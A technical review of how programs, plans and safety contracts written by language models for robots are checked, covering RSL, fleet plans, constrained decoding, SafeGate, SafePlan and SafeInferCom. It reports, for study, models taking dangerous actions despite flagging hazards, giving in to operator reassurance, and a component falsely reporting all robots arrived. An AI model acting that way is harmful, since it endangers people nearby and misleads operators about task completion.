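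A restricted language also suits small models on a robot's own computer, which may generate only one token (a word or part of a word) per second. But it limits what users can ask for. The language of Chen and colleagues has no loops, so the model has to write eight statements to make the robot repeat "go forward one metre, then turn right" four times. It also has no conditions, so the model cannot write "wait until the door opens".

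### Twelve keywords and a compiler

The framework, called NRTrans, translates English into Robot Skill Language (RSL). RSL has twelve keywords. Six move the robot's base (`forward`, `backward`, `turnleft`, `turnright`, `approach` and `goto`), four turn the camera, `perceive` builds a map, and `grasp` picks up an object. There is no keyword for putting an object down. Each statement consists of a keyword, its parameters and a semicolon, so "approach the workbench, then grasp a tool" becomes:

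```
approach workbench;
grasp tool;
```

The prompt gives the model the grammar rules, the user's task and, optionally, one example per keyword. The RSL compiler splits the model's answer into tokens and checks them against the rules. For instance, `approach` must be followed by one object name and `goto` by two numbers. The first word of a statement determines what may follow, so the parser never has to look more than one token ahead. If every statement fits a rule, the compiler translates them into Python calls to the robot's interface.

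If a statement breaks a rule, a component called the debugger describes the error in one of nine short messages. Five of them are:

| Statement | Message |
|---|---|
| `APPROACH table;` | Keywords should be lowercase |
| `move 1.5;` | The command is illegal |
| `forward table;` | Parameter types are invalid |
| `goto 1;` | The number of parameters is illegal |
| `approach table` | The statement must end with a semicolon |

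NRTrans adds the message to the prompt, and the model writes the program again. Chen and colleagues call this loop "feedback-based fine-tuning", although it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Other systems use similar loops. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) describes a parser that checks a command against permitted actions, such as "Bringing", and prompts the model again with a list of the unsupported elements. In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a model writes behaviour trees for robot swarms, and each tree is checked against a whitelist of primitives.

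### What the correctness guarantee covers

A program that passes the RSL compiler contains only known commands, each with the right number and kinds of parameters. If the code generator works properly, the Python it produces will call functions that exist. Chen and colleagues guarantee no more than this. RSL statements have no preconditions, so the compiler would accept a program that grasps a second object while the gripper still holds the first.

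The types are as coarse as those in ONERA's RobotLanguage. Numbers have no units, while the test tasks give angles in radians. If a model writes `turnleft 90;` for a quarter turn, the program compiles, and a robot that uses radians would spin more than 14 times. Chen and colleagues say they require positive numbers so that `forward` can't drive the robot backwards. But the number rule in their sample prompt allows a minus sign, and `goto` needs negative coordinates to reach much of a typical map. Separate types for distances and coordinates would allow negative coordinates but not negative distances.

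The experiments measured a "success rate", the share of programs that pass the compiler and have a uniform format the robot can execute, and "accuracy", the share that complete the requested task. Accuracy doesn't count the robot's location and pose, although half the skills exist to change them. The 25 tasks for a Tiago robot ranged from "turn left 1 rad" to "approach the table, look for a cup, and grasp it carefully".

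| Model and prompt | Passed the compiler | Did the task | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 24 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), with examples | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 1.4 |

Without examples, only 12 of GPT-4o's first attempts compiled, and feedback from the compiler's error messages raised this to 23. At least six of those 23 still didn't do the task. The feedback loop can do little to correct these programs, because it stops once a program compiles, and the error messages cover only grammar. Across all five models, NRTrans improved on ProgPrompt by an average of 53.6 per cent in success rate but only 9.6 per cent in accuracy, so most of its advantage was in the grammatical form of the programs. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones would presumably make fewer mistakes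 in both grammar and the task itself, but the compiler would still detect only the grammatical ones.

### A second language model checks the meaning

Woods and Seifi (2026), in *SkillComposer*, also try to check the meaning of a program. Their simulated care robot starts with five functions, for getting information, moving to an object, moving to a position, grasping and releasing. A language model writes the plan as a list of calls in JSON, a text format with named fields. A second language model judges whether the plan satisfies the request. If the second model approves the plan, an ordinary program checks that every function exists and has valid arguments. The first model can revise a rejected plan up to five times. If the fifth revision is also rejected, the user receives an error message and the robot doesn't move.

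Woods and Seifi ran 40 prompts five times with each of four versions of the system. One group of prompts required several steps with a person, such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana. The first model alone succeeded in 2 per cent of these runs, while the system with checks and revisions succeeded in 98 per cent. The first model's plans averaged 1.5 calls before revision and 10.4 after. Most of the failed plans were therefore probably well formed but far too short, so a type check would have accepted them.

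The model that judges the plans also makes mistakes, and nobody has a bound on how often. On prompts about spatial relations, such as moving the rightmost banana to the left of a can, 24 per cent of runs failed even with both checks. The checks also made generation four to five times slower. In a study with 12 novices, participants completed a rearranging task 92 per cent of the time with the full system and 50 per cent with the first model alone. On a task that involved feeding a person, they did slightly worse with the full system, completing it 67 per cent of the time compared with 75 per cent with the first model alone.

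SkillComposer also adds new skills to its library, each made from a sequence of calls that recurs in accepted plans. It expands each new skill into the original five functions before execution, so the type check still covers only known functions. However, a language model writes the new skill's name and description, and a type check can't verify that the description is accurate. On the spatial prompts, success fell from 76 to 40 per cent when the learned skills were available, though the results varied widely between prompts.

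### Four questions about a fleet of robots

*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a typed plan after it passes the type check. In the study, an operator writes a command for a fleet of 20 simulated wheeled robots on a map of about 67 by 38 metres. A language model turns the command into a plan, a path planner coordinates the robots' routes, and each robot's navigation software follows that robot's route.

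The plan is a tree with four kinds of leaf. `mapf`, named after multi-agent path finding, sends a set of robots to a set of goals. `formation` arranges robots around a leader and holds them there, `disband` releases them, and `idle` does nothing but can give a reason for asking the operator. Two kinds of inner node, `sequence` and `parallel`, combine the leaves. In simplified notation, a plan to assemble a column and move it might look like this:

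```
sequence
  formation  leader 0, followers [1, 2, 3]
             offsets_x [-1.5, -3.0, -4.5]
             offsets_y [0, 0, 0]
  mapf       robots [0], goals [(12.0, 4.5)]
```

The offsets give each follower's position in metres relative to the leader, robot 0, so the three followers line up behind it. When the leader moves, the followers move with it.

A node can behave differently from what its name suggests. For a `parallel` node, the executor merges compatible `mapf` leaves into one request, then carries out the other actions one after another. If it meets an `idle` leaf while doing this, it replaces that whole part of the tree with `idle`. A model that writes "robots 1 to 4 go to the lab while robot 5 stays idle" as a `parallel` node could therefore produce a valid plan in which no robot moves.

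Tuzov and colleagues distinguish four questions about such a plan.

| Question | What it asks | Check in the fleet system |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Are the node types and fields permitted? | A validator that goes through the whole tree |
| Task meaning | Do the robots and goals match the command? | A few specific rules, such as one carrier per load |
| Geometric feasibility | Can the robots or the formation get through? | The path planner, using an approximate outline |
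| Completion | Did the robots reach the required places in the required order? | An evaluator that samples positions during the run |

A plan can have the right typed structure but the wrong meaning. Even a plan with the right meaning can send the robot through a gap that is too narrow, or carry out a command that is itself dangerous.

Other systems check whether movements are geometrically feasible before the robot makes them. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) first reject malformed calls, then check each planned movement of a physical arm for reachability and collisions. The arm succeeded in up to 80 per cent of ten trials on each pouring task and in 90 per cent on a grasp-and-place task, so even plans that pass both checks can fail in execution.

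### Forty-four commands, with and without a schema

To measure how often language models write acceptable plans, Tuzov and colleagues prepared 44 test cases covering navigation, formations, combined actions and commands that the model should refer back to the operator. Each model answered each case five times, giving 220 responses per setting. A parser extracted the plan from each response and checked its structure. Additional checks written for each case tested some of the command's requirements, but no robots moved in this benchmark.

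Some models also ran with a schema, a formal description of the permitted JSON, which the serving software enforced by restricting the model's output. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed. The local models ran on a single graphics card, and outside providers ran the hosted ones.

| Model | Without schema | With schema |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, local | 70.0 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, local | 71.4 | not reported |
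| Qwen2.5-14B, local | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, local | 78.6 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B, local | 87.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, hosted | 90.5 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hosted | 89.5 | 80.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, hosted | 91.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hosted | 93.2 | 95.0 |

Without a schema, 259 of the 1,100 local responses failed. Only 34 of these contained JSON the parser couldn't read. Another 82 failed because of problems with formation fields, 81 because of problems with the plan's structure, and one because it named the wrong robots.

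A plan can pass the benchmark without doing what the operator asked. In one case, the model must send particular robots to particular coordinates, but the checks cover only the robots' numbers and whether there are enough distinct goals. A response could send every robot to the wrong place and still pass. In another case, the checks cover the number of steps and the presence of an `idle` leaf, but not the navigation the operator requested. The pass rates therefore probably overstate how often the plans were right, by an amount the benchmark can't measure.

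### Why enforcing a schema can lower the score

Language models generate text one token at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. A constrained decoder removes the tokens that would break the schema and scales up the rest:

P_C(s) = P(s) / Z for permitted tokens, and 0 for all others.

Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Suppose a model begins its answer with an opening brace 80 per cent of the time and with "Sure" the other 20 per cent. If the schema permits only the brace, Z is 0.8, and every answer that starts with a brace becomes 1.25 times as likely.

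Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Decoding* that a schema can't make a correct answer less likely, as long as the schema permits that answer and the preceding reasoning is unchanged. In their tests with matched prompts and output formats, constrained decoding did at least as well as free generation. They attribute most of the losses in earlier experiments to differences in prompts and formats.

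The condition about reasoning matters for robot plans because a model that would have begun with "Sure, robots 3 and 5 are free, so..." can't write out that reasoning if its first character has to be a brace. The proof also treats the correct answer as a single string. But the same JSON object can be written with different field orders and spacing, and a decoder that permits only one version may force the model to use one in which it performs worse.

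*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a large loss of this general kind. A small model that turned requests into calendar entries got 91.5 per cent of them right when the format was only described in the prompt, but 48.0 per cent when the same format was enforced. Every entry had a valid structure in both settings. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong, including one that changed a 30-minute meeting to 180 minutes. A robot's `forward` command could go wrong in the same way, since 5 and 50 are both valid numbers.

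How much enforcing the grammar changes accuracy depends heavily on the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on one model, 4.4 on another and 25.3 on a third. In Ray's tests, enforcement improved the accuracy of one small model that was poor at writing JSON unaided.

Tuzov and colleagues don't explain why the local Qwen3.5-9B's pass rate fell from 87.3 to 19.1 per cent. With the schema, 42 of its 220 responses passed. All of them came from 10 of the 44 cases, out of a possible 50 passes in those cases. The schema therefore seems to have made some kinds of command fail every time, instead of adding occasional random errors.

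One possible cause is that the answer was cut off. *Inference for Reasoning Models* traces one impossibly low score to truncated thinking, and the local fleet models could write at most 2,048 tokens, while the hosted ones could write 8,192. The hosted version of the same model scored higher with the schema, at 51.4 per cent. But the smaller Qwen3.5-4B also had the 2,048-token limit and improved with the schema, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

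One remedy is to let the model work out its answer freely and enforce the schema only when it writes the final version. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), this raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent, and every answer was still in the required format.

Enforcing a schema prevents a model from omitting an action only if the schema requires that action. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, asked small models to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model wrote only the search call, with or without enforcement. Enforcement did not add the email call because the schema required at least one call, and the search met that requirement. Another model wrote both calls under enforcement, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

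### Eighteen completed missions

In the fleet simulations, robots had to visit places and carry loads between them. The shorter mission had four visits and one carry task, and the longer one had six visits and three carry tasks. Tuzov and colleagues report that the robots completed every task in all 18 runs, five of which used a fixed script instead of a language model.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the choice of which runs to include depended partly on their outcomes. The largest model originally completed the shorter mission in three of five runs and stalled after four of the five tasks in the other two. The developers then added a rule to the software, repeated the two failed runs successfully, and replaced the failures with the repeats. Tuzov and colleagues disclose this and don't claim a general completion rate. The scripted runs were also faster, taking about 204 simulated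 seconds on the shorter mission, compared with 252 and 260 for the runs with language models.

The evaluator also defines completion narrowly. It samples the robots' positions five times a second and counts a visit as complete when any robot is within 1.5 metres of the target. For a carry task, it records the first robot detected in the pickup zone and counts the task as complete when that same robot appears in the drop-off zone. The robots carried nothing. A robot that drove through both zones on its way somewhere else would complete the task, and a real load could have fallen off without affecting the score. The evaluator doesn't check for collisions either.

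### Plans that passed the check and went wrong

If an operator asks the fleet to move cargo from Security to Admin, one robot should go to Security and then to Admin. In three of the 13 language-model runs, the saved plan sent an extra robot to a pickup already assigned to another robot. Each assignment was valid on its own, and the plan format had no rule against two robots sharing a pickup.

The new rule, called the single-carrier guard, keeps the robot that the plan also sends to the drop-off and deletes the other robot's trip. The guard made this correction in the two repeated runs. The evaluator's method may explain why the extra robot could stall a mission. If that robot reached the pickup first, the evaluator would wait for it to appear at the drop-off, where the plan never sent it. But the three runs with an uncorrected extra robot also completed the mission, so the runs don't show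 how much the guard helped.

The same is true of a guard for shared destinations. In the longer mission, two carriers had the same drop-off point. Both runs before the guard was added completed eight of nine tasks, and all three runs afterward completed nine. The two groups also differed in software version and in the provider that ran the model. Even without those differences, if two of the five runs failed at random, they would be the two earlier runs one time in ten.

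Another fault concerned meaning and then geometry. An operator asked for a column, and the model wrote the offsets shown in the plan above. When the operator repeated the request later in the session, the model wrote

offsets_x = [0, 0, 0], offsets_y = [1.5, −1.5, 3.0],

which puts the robots side by side. The validator accepted the plan because each list still had three numbers. The robots formed the line within a few seconds, and the software reported a stable formation. On the next move, the path planner found no route for the group, whose outline it approximates by enlarging the leader's. The operator thus learned of a problem only after the robots had assembled, and the rejection concerned the route, not the shape.

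A program could easily detect this particular error, since all the sideways offsets in a column are zero. But the formation's description contains a leader, followers and offsets, and the word "column" appears only in the operator's command. To apply the rule, the validator would need the requested shape as a separate field.

In a different session, the path-planning component reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0, which the operator had asked for, was still at its starting position. A replan had removed robot 0 from the set of robots whose arrival the component checked. Let R be the set of requested robots and R′ the set that remains after replanning. The component established

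arrived(r) for every r in R′,

but the operator needed this for every r in R. The result carries over only if R′ contains all of R. If replanning had removed every robot, the report would have been true immediately. In this session, the final record in the operator's chat did mark the mission as unsuccessful, so the misleading message didn't determine the overall verdict.

### When a correction changes the accepted plan

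Guards like these run after the language model has written its plan, so the robots may execute a different plan. The fleet software can convert values to the required type, remove a robot's trip, move an occupied goal and choose a free position when a goal is blocked. Because the structural check was run on the plan before these corrections, its result applies to the corrected plan only if the corrections preserve the property that was checked.

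Some corrections do preserve what the plan was meant to achieve. The guard for shared destinations moved two goals 0.75 metres from the centre of the drop-off zone, in opposite directions. Both stayed inside the zone, which has a radius of 1.5 metres. Because the guard is ordinary deterministic code, a developer could prove that it never moves a goal out of its zone, whereas nobody can prove anything comparable about the language model.

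The path planner's substitution of a free position has no such link to the task. In one run, the planner replaced a blocked goal with a free position, and the formation manager then did not assemble the group because robot 3 was 1.97 metres from its place, more than the permitted 0.5 metres. Both components followed their own rules, and the program executing the plan detected the failure only when the step timed out.

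Tuzov and colleagues recommend reporting the requested, planned, skipped and arrived robots separately, together with the goals the robots actually received. Such a report would have shown at once that robot 0 was missing. To detect such a loss automatically, a checker has to compare the corrected plan with the original command, which requires a machine-readable version of the command's requirements, such as a list of robots that must arrive. If a language model writes that list too, it can also omit robot 0 from the list.

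## Screening commands and checking task contracts: SafeGate

A plan can pass a type check and still carry out a dangerous command. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which screens the command before a planner turns it into actions. A language model lists the command's hazards, and fixed rules determine whether the robot may proceed. If it may, SafeGate writes a contract for that task, checks the plan against the contract and monitors the robot as it works.

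The definition of safety follows ISO 12100, an international standard for machinery. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as hot liquid, and a hazardous situation is a state in which a person is exposed to it. A command c is safe in scene E for user u if

∀ s ∈ Trace, ∀ h ∈ HS(c, E, u): ¬h(s).

Trace contains the states the robot passes through, and HS is the set of foreseeable hazardous situations. The condition becomes easier to satisfy as HS shrinks, and if HS is empty, every plan counts as safe. In SafeGate, the language model's list takes the place of HS.

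### Twelve cells and a library of templates

The model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person the robot will serve, and a list of the robot's abilities. It then fills in a matrix. The first row covers the command alone, the second adds the scene, and the third adds the person. The columns are for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. An operational hazard is a task beyond the robot's abilities. A consequential hazard is one the robot leaves behind after a successful action, such as a box someone could trip over.

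For each hazard, the model records how it could cause harm, how severe it is, whether the robot can prevent it and how certain the model is. It also lists missing information and marks which items are critical to the decision.

SafeGate then tries to match each hazard to a template. Each template contains conditions that prevent one class of hazard, with variables for the objects and people involved. Obi and colleagues wrote the first templates, drawing on ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots.

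### Authorise, defer or reject

The decision gate is ordinary deterministic code. It goes through six rules in order, and the first one that applies decides.

| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A matched hazard is severe and the robot can't prevent it | Reject |
| R1b | A matched hazard is severe and may or may not be preventable | Defer and ask the user |
| R2 | A listed hazard has no template | Defer until someone adds one |
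| R3 | Critical information is missing | Defer and ask the user |
| R3b | A matched hazard is of critical severity, but the model is unsure about it | Defer and ask the user |
| R4 | None of the above | Authorise |

By default, "severe" means the top two of five levels, high and critical. R1 is meant for commands such as throwing a knife at someone.

SafeGate authorises a command with a hazard of moderate severity that the robot can't prevent, because the command passes the first five rules. The rules therefore don't guarantee that every identified hazard is preventable by the time R4 applies, although Obi and colleagues say it is.

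R2 has a different kind of weakness. SafeGate asks the user to create the missing template, so the person who wants the task done may also write its safety conditions. If those conditions are too weak, the same command will pass next time.

### The contract for one task

For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the conditions from all the matched templates into a contract

C = (I, G, A).

The invariants in I must hold in every state. The guards in G must hold just before particular actions. The abort conditions in A describe dangers and must never become true. SafeGate compiles a new contract for each command, whereas an ONERA developer writes each skill's contract once. The contract doesn't cover who may give the command, so that requires a separate permission check at run time.

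SafeGate rewrites the contract as plain-language instructions for the planner, which is also a language model. It then executes the resulting plan symbolically. Starting from the known state s₀, it applies the declared effects of each action aᵢ to obtain the next state sᵢ. A state includes the robot's location, what it is holding, where objects are, whether they are hot or sharp, and how far away people are. The plan passes if

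- sᵢ ⊨ φ for every invariant φ and every i,
- sᵢ₋₁ ⊨ g for every guard g that applies to aᵢ, and
- sᵢ ⊭ α for every abort condition α and every i.

The symbol ⊨ means the condition is true in that state. If the plan fails, SafeGate allows a fixed number of repairs and then rejects the command.

### Hot coffee for a six-year-old

Obi and colleagues give the example command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" but don't work through it, so the details here are illustrative. The coffee is in the kitchen, the daughter is in the living room, and the profile doesn't include her age.

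The model lists scalding as a severe but preventable hazard, and the library has a template for hot drinks. The model also marks the daughter's age as critical missing information. R1, R1b and R2 don't apply, but R3 does, so SafeGate asks how old she is. Her father answers that she is six. The model repeats its analysis with this information, no longer lists anything as missing, and R4 authorises the command with this contract:

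| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Invariant | While the robot holds hot coffee, the child is more than 1 metre away |
| Guard on `handover` | The coffee isn't hot |
| Abort condition | Hot coffee is on the low table |

The planner proposes `pick(coffee); goto(living_room); handover(coffee, daughter)`. The first three states are:

| State | Robot | Coffee | Distance d to the child |
|---|---|---|---|
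| s₀ | in the kitchen, gripper empty | hot, on the counter | over 3 m |
| s₁, after `pick` | in the kitchen, holding the coffee | hot | over 3 m |
| s₂, after `goto` | in the living room, holding the coffee | hot | 0 to 3 m |

SafeGate uses the SMT solver Z3 for its constraint checks. Obi and colleagues don't show the encoding, but one natural method is to ask Z3 for a violation. For the invariant in s₂, the query would be

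hot ∧ holding ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 3 ∧ d ≤ 1.

Z3 can satisfy this, for example with d = 0.5, so the plan fails. The guard on `handover` fails too, because the coffee is still hot in s₂.

Suppose the robot also has a skill `cool`, which waits 20 minutes and whose declared effect is that the drink is no longer hot. The planner puts `cool(coffee)` at the start of the plan. "Hot" is false in every later state, so no value of d satisfies the query, and Z3 reports it as unsatisfiable. The guard therefore holds, and the plan passes.

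### Commands, simulations and a physical robot

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on a synthetic benchmark of 230 commands. They compared SafeGate with two earlier systems that use temporal logic, SELP and RoboGuard. SELP translates the user's command into a formula and restricts the plan to satisfy it, while RoboGuard translates general safety rules into formulas for the current scene. All three used the language model GPT-4o. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own, each with a single prompt. The table gives percentages.

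| Method | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8 | 0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8 | 0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0 | 0 | 71.7 |
| SELP | 85.5 | 26.0 | can't defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7 | 39.0 | can't defer |

The percentages correspond to 83 safe, 100 unsafe and 46 ambiguous commands, which add up to 229, one short of 230. GPT-4o alone also stopped all 100 unsafe commands, so SafeGate's advantage is that it let through more of the safe ones, 77 compared with 43. The comparison with SELP is less informative because SELP assumes the command is safe and works only on the plan, as Obi and colleagues point out.

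SafeGate rejected 96 of the 100 unsafe commands and deferred the other four. Only R1 can reject a command at this stage, so in all 96 cases GPT-4o must have listed a hazard that it rated severe and unpreventable. The result is therefore mostly evidence that GPT-4o recognised these particular dangers. Even if the commands were a random sample of unsafe requests, 100 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

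SafeGate's results on the ambiguous commands are more troubling. It should have asked for more information on all 46, but did so for only 13. Obi and colleagues don't report how many of the other 33 it authorised or rejected, and the zero in the table doesn't cover them. They also report no ablation (a test with one component removed), so the experiment can't separate the effects of the matrix, the templates and the rules.

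They then ran 30 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. Ten were dangerous because they combined harmless elements, ten because information was missing, and ten because of the state in which the robot would leave the room. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. But every scenario was hazardous, so a gate that refused every command would have done as well as SafeGate. And because SafeGate authorised nothing, the simulation didn't test its contracts.

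The experiments on a physical robot did include the contracts and the monitor. Obi and colleagues describe the results as positive but give no numbers, so there is no measurement of how often the last three stages prevent an accident.

### Hazards missing from the list

If the model lists a hazard that has no template, R2 stops the robot. If the model doesn't list the hazard, none of the first five rules can apply to it, and R4 authorises the command unless something else on the list triggers one of those rules. The contract then has no condition for that hazard, so the plan verifier and the monitor don't check for it either. If the model had listed only the risk of spilling coffee on the carpet, for example, SafeGate would have compiled a contract about the carpet, and the plan to hand a six-year-old hot coffee could have passed.

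The matrix makes the model consider each kind of hazard, but it can't ensure that the answers are complete. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar structure for engineering safety analysis. A program creates a slot for each way each control action could be unsafe, and a language model must fill the slot or justify leaving it out. Models from five vendors still identified between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Some of this range may reflect differences between the systems, but the model also determines the number of slots, because it lists the control actions in an earlier step.

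*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six newer models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction was harmless but something in the scene made it dangerous. The models chose the dangerous action in 14 per cent of runs when asked in a chat what a robot should do, and in 47 per cent when they controlled a simulated arm. Three open-weight models accounted for this increase. In 73 per cent of unsafe runs, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. For example, one model poured bleach into hydrochloric acid after warning that this would release chlorine gas.

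A deterministic gate could prevent many of these failures, because it blocks the action whenever the model lists a severe, unpreventable hazard. It can't help when the model leaves the hazard off the list. In Alt's experiment, the model didn't mention the hazard in 3 per cent of unsafe runs when it gave a single answer, and in 32 per cent when it controlled the robot step by step. The lower figure is probably the better guide to SafeGate, whose analysis resembles the single answer and explicitly requires a list of hazards. Both figures are shares of unsafe runs, so neither measures how often models miss hazards overall. They also depend on how much of its reasoning each model shows, and the GPT models showed very little.

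Even when a model recognises a danger, the user may talk it out of objecting. Pressure from the operator preceded 41 per cent of the unsafe runs, and most of the models that gave in did so after a simple reassurance. SafeGate is vulnerable to this when it defers, because the user's reply goes into the next hazard analysis. If the father had answered "she's fine with hot drinks", the second list might have left out the scald.

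Some dangers depend on how the robot carries out the command. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* gives the example "Place down the knife, a child is nearby."

The request is well meant, but the robot could put the knife within the child's reach. The same 2026 work reports safety awareness of 71 to 81 per cent for three proprietary reasoning models and below 57 per cent for the other groups of models. A SafeGate contract could forbid placing the knife on the low table if the hazard is on the list.

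### When an action doesn't have its declared effect

If the coffee is in an insulated mug, it may still be hot after `cool` has waited 20 minutes. But the verifier would treat it as cool in every later state, and the plan would pass.

The runtime monitor can catch this only if it measures the temperature. If it infers "not hot" from the declared effect of `cool`, it makes the same mistake as the verifier. The monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions afterwards.

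The monitor also doesn't check invariants during an action. If the child runs up to the robot halfway through `goto`, the monitor evaluates the invariant only once the robot has arrived. ONERA's skillset manager, by contrast, can end a skill as soon as an invariant becomes false. After a violation, SafeGate's monitor halts the robot and blocks all further actions. This prevents the planner from overriding the stop, but a robot holding hot coffee that halts beside a child can't back away or put the cup down.

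In *LEASH* (2026), a model instead gives each proposed action a safety score, and the action goes ahead only if the score reaches a threshold. The planner can replace a blocked action with a safer one. The score also depends on the current camera images, so the model may respond to a danger that appeared after the task began. But the decision is based on the model's score instead of rules that a person can inspect.

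### SafePlan: logic inside a prompt

The same research group had earlier relied on a language model for the decision as well. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2025), in *SafePlan*, have the model judge a command in three layers, which concern society, the organisation and the individual. One of the rules is

HarmTo(a, e) → Forbidden,

where a is the action and e the person it affects. Although the rules look like formal logic, they are part of the prompt, and no separate program evaluates them. The model decides whether the action harms the person and also whether to follow the rule. Anything that no rule forbids is permissible by default, as under R4.

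If a command passes, the model writes invariants, preconditions and postconditions for it. These guide the generation of the robot's code, and a language model then checks the code against them.

Obi and colleagues tested SafePlan's command screening with three models on 127 safe and 494 unsafe commands. Screening cut the models' acceptance of unsafe commands from 61–86 per cent to 6–8 per cent, but it also cut their acceptance of safe commands from 100 per cent to 57–71 per cent. SafeGate's figures look better, but they aren't directly comparable because SafeGate was tested on different commands.

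SafePlan's results on 18 simulated tasks need careful interpretation because the score also counts faulty programs that the system blocked as successes. GPT-4o with SafePlan scored 100 per cent on the six tasks that tested reasoning about the scene, although it ran none of them.

A specification written by a model can even turn a danger into a requirement. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, tested SafePlan and RoboGuard against a system of their own. One command told the robot to take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet. SafePlan's screening accepted this as a routine audit, and its later stages made moving the detector the goal, so the plan passed the final check. In another case, RoboGuard's model was supposed to prevent an oven from being left on, but wrote the formula

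G ¬switchoff(oven),

which forbids the robot to turn the oven off. A person who writes a SafeGate template is less likely to make this mistake, though SafeGate could still match a hazard to the wrong template.

Taheri and colleagues also tested SafePlan on 97 long instructions, most of which combined harmless requests with a harmful one. SafePlan accepted harmful requests in five cases and handled only 19 instructions correctly, largely because it accepts or refuses an instruction as a whole. SafeGate also makes one decision per command, so to refuse a harmful request it would have to refuse the harmless ones too.

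### Checking a plan while the model is still reasoning

*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes the specification as given and checks candidate plans while a language model is still working on them. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system pauses it and has it write out its current plan on a separate branch. A validator checks this plan against the specification, which is written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems.

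If the plan is valid, SafeInferCom stops and returns it. If the plan breaks no rule but doesn't reach the goal, the model continues. If an action is unsafe, the model receives a description of the error. If the same kind of error persists at three checkpoints in a row, the model receives a stronger prompt to rethink the plan. In the standard tests, "unsafe" mostly means that an action's precondition is false, as when the robot tries to move a block that has another block on top of it.

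Stopping early matters because a model can find a correct plan and then abandon it. In 84 per cent of the largest model's failures on one set of lift-scheduling problems, it had already produced a valid plan. The table shows the percentage of 500 problems that each of three sizes of the same model solved.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
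| SafeInferCom | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| SafeInferCom with up to three rounds | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

Extracting a plan from unfinished reasoning is error-prone. In a manual check of 128 extracted plans, 87.5 per cent matched the reasoning they came from. Extraction errors don't undermine the final check, because the validator examines the same plan that SafeInferCom returns. They can only lead to misleading feedback or wasted computation.

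Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 500 problems. The language model is more useful where there is a validator but no ready-made planner, as in the household simulator VirtualHome. Running SafeInferCom for several rounds there raised the largest model's success rate from 34 to 61 per cent.

Xu and colleagues state that a plan is valid only relative to the supplied specification. Validity doesn't rule out errors in translating the task, facts missing from the model, or failures of perception and execution. If SafeInferCom used a SafeGate contract as its specification, it wouldn't check for any hazard that the contract omitted. In their demonstration with a physical arm, a vision-language model converts a camera image of blocks into the starting state. If it misreads which block is on top, the validator can approve a plan for an arrangement that isn't on the table.

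## Skills that a language model writes and revises: VASO

SafeGate writes a new contract for each command but doesn't change the robot's skills. A language model can also write the skills themselves. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes programs in which the model calls a function that doesn't exist yet and then defines it. In *Skeptic* (2026), a model repairs its robot programs after failed runs and keeps what it has learned for later tasks.

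Earlier results no longer cover the skill library after it changes. SkiNet's safety results cover every plan built from the declared skills, so a developer who adds a skill has to build and check the net again. When a skill's body changes, the count of its successful test runs restarts at zero. A skill's contract is also less trustworthy when a model writes the skill, because the model may have written the contract too and made the same mistake in both.

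*VASO*, presented anonymously in June 2026, uses a model checker to find faults in such skills and a language model to correct them. Its developers tried it on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and on a quadcopter running the PX4 flight software.

### What a skill contains

The language model receives the robot's basic commands and a set of global rules. The Jackal has two commands, one to set its velocity and one to check whether an object detector detects a named object. The model returns a skill with four parts, shown here for `drive`.

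| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global rules | Apply to every skill on the robot | G (people_observed → X stop) |
| Local rule | Applies only to this skill | If the way is ever clear, the robot moves at some point |
| Labelling function | Connects propositions to sensors and commands | `people_observed()` asks the detector for "people" |
| Plan template | Shows the planner how to use the skill | A loop that looks for people and obstacles, then drives |

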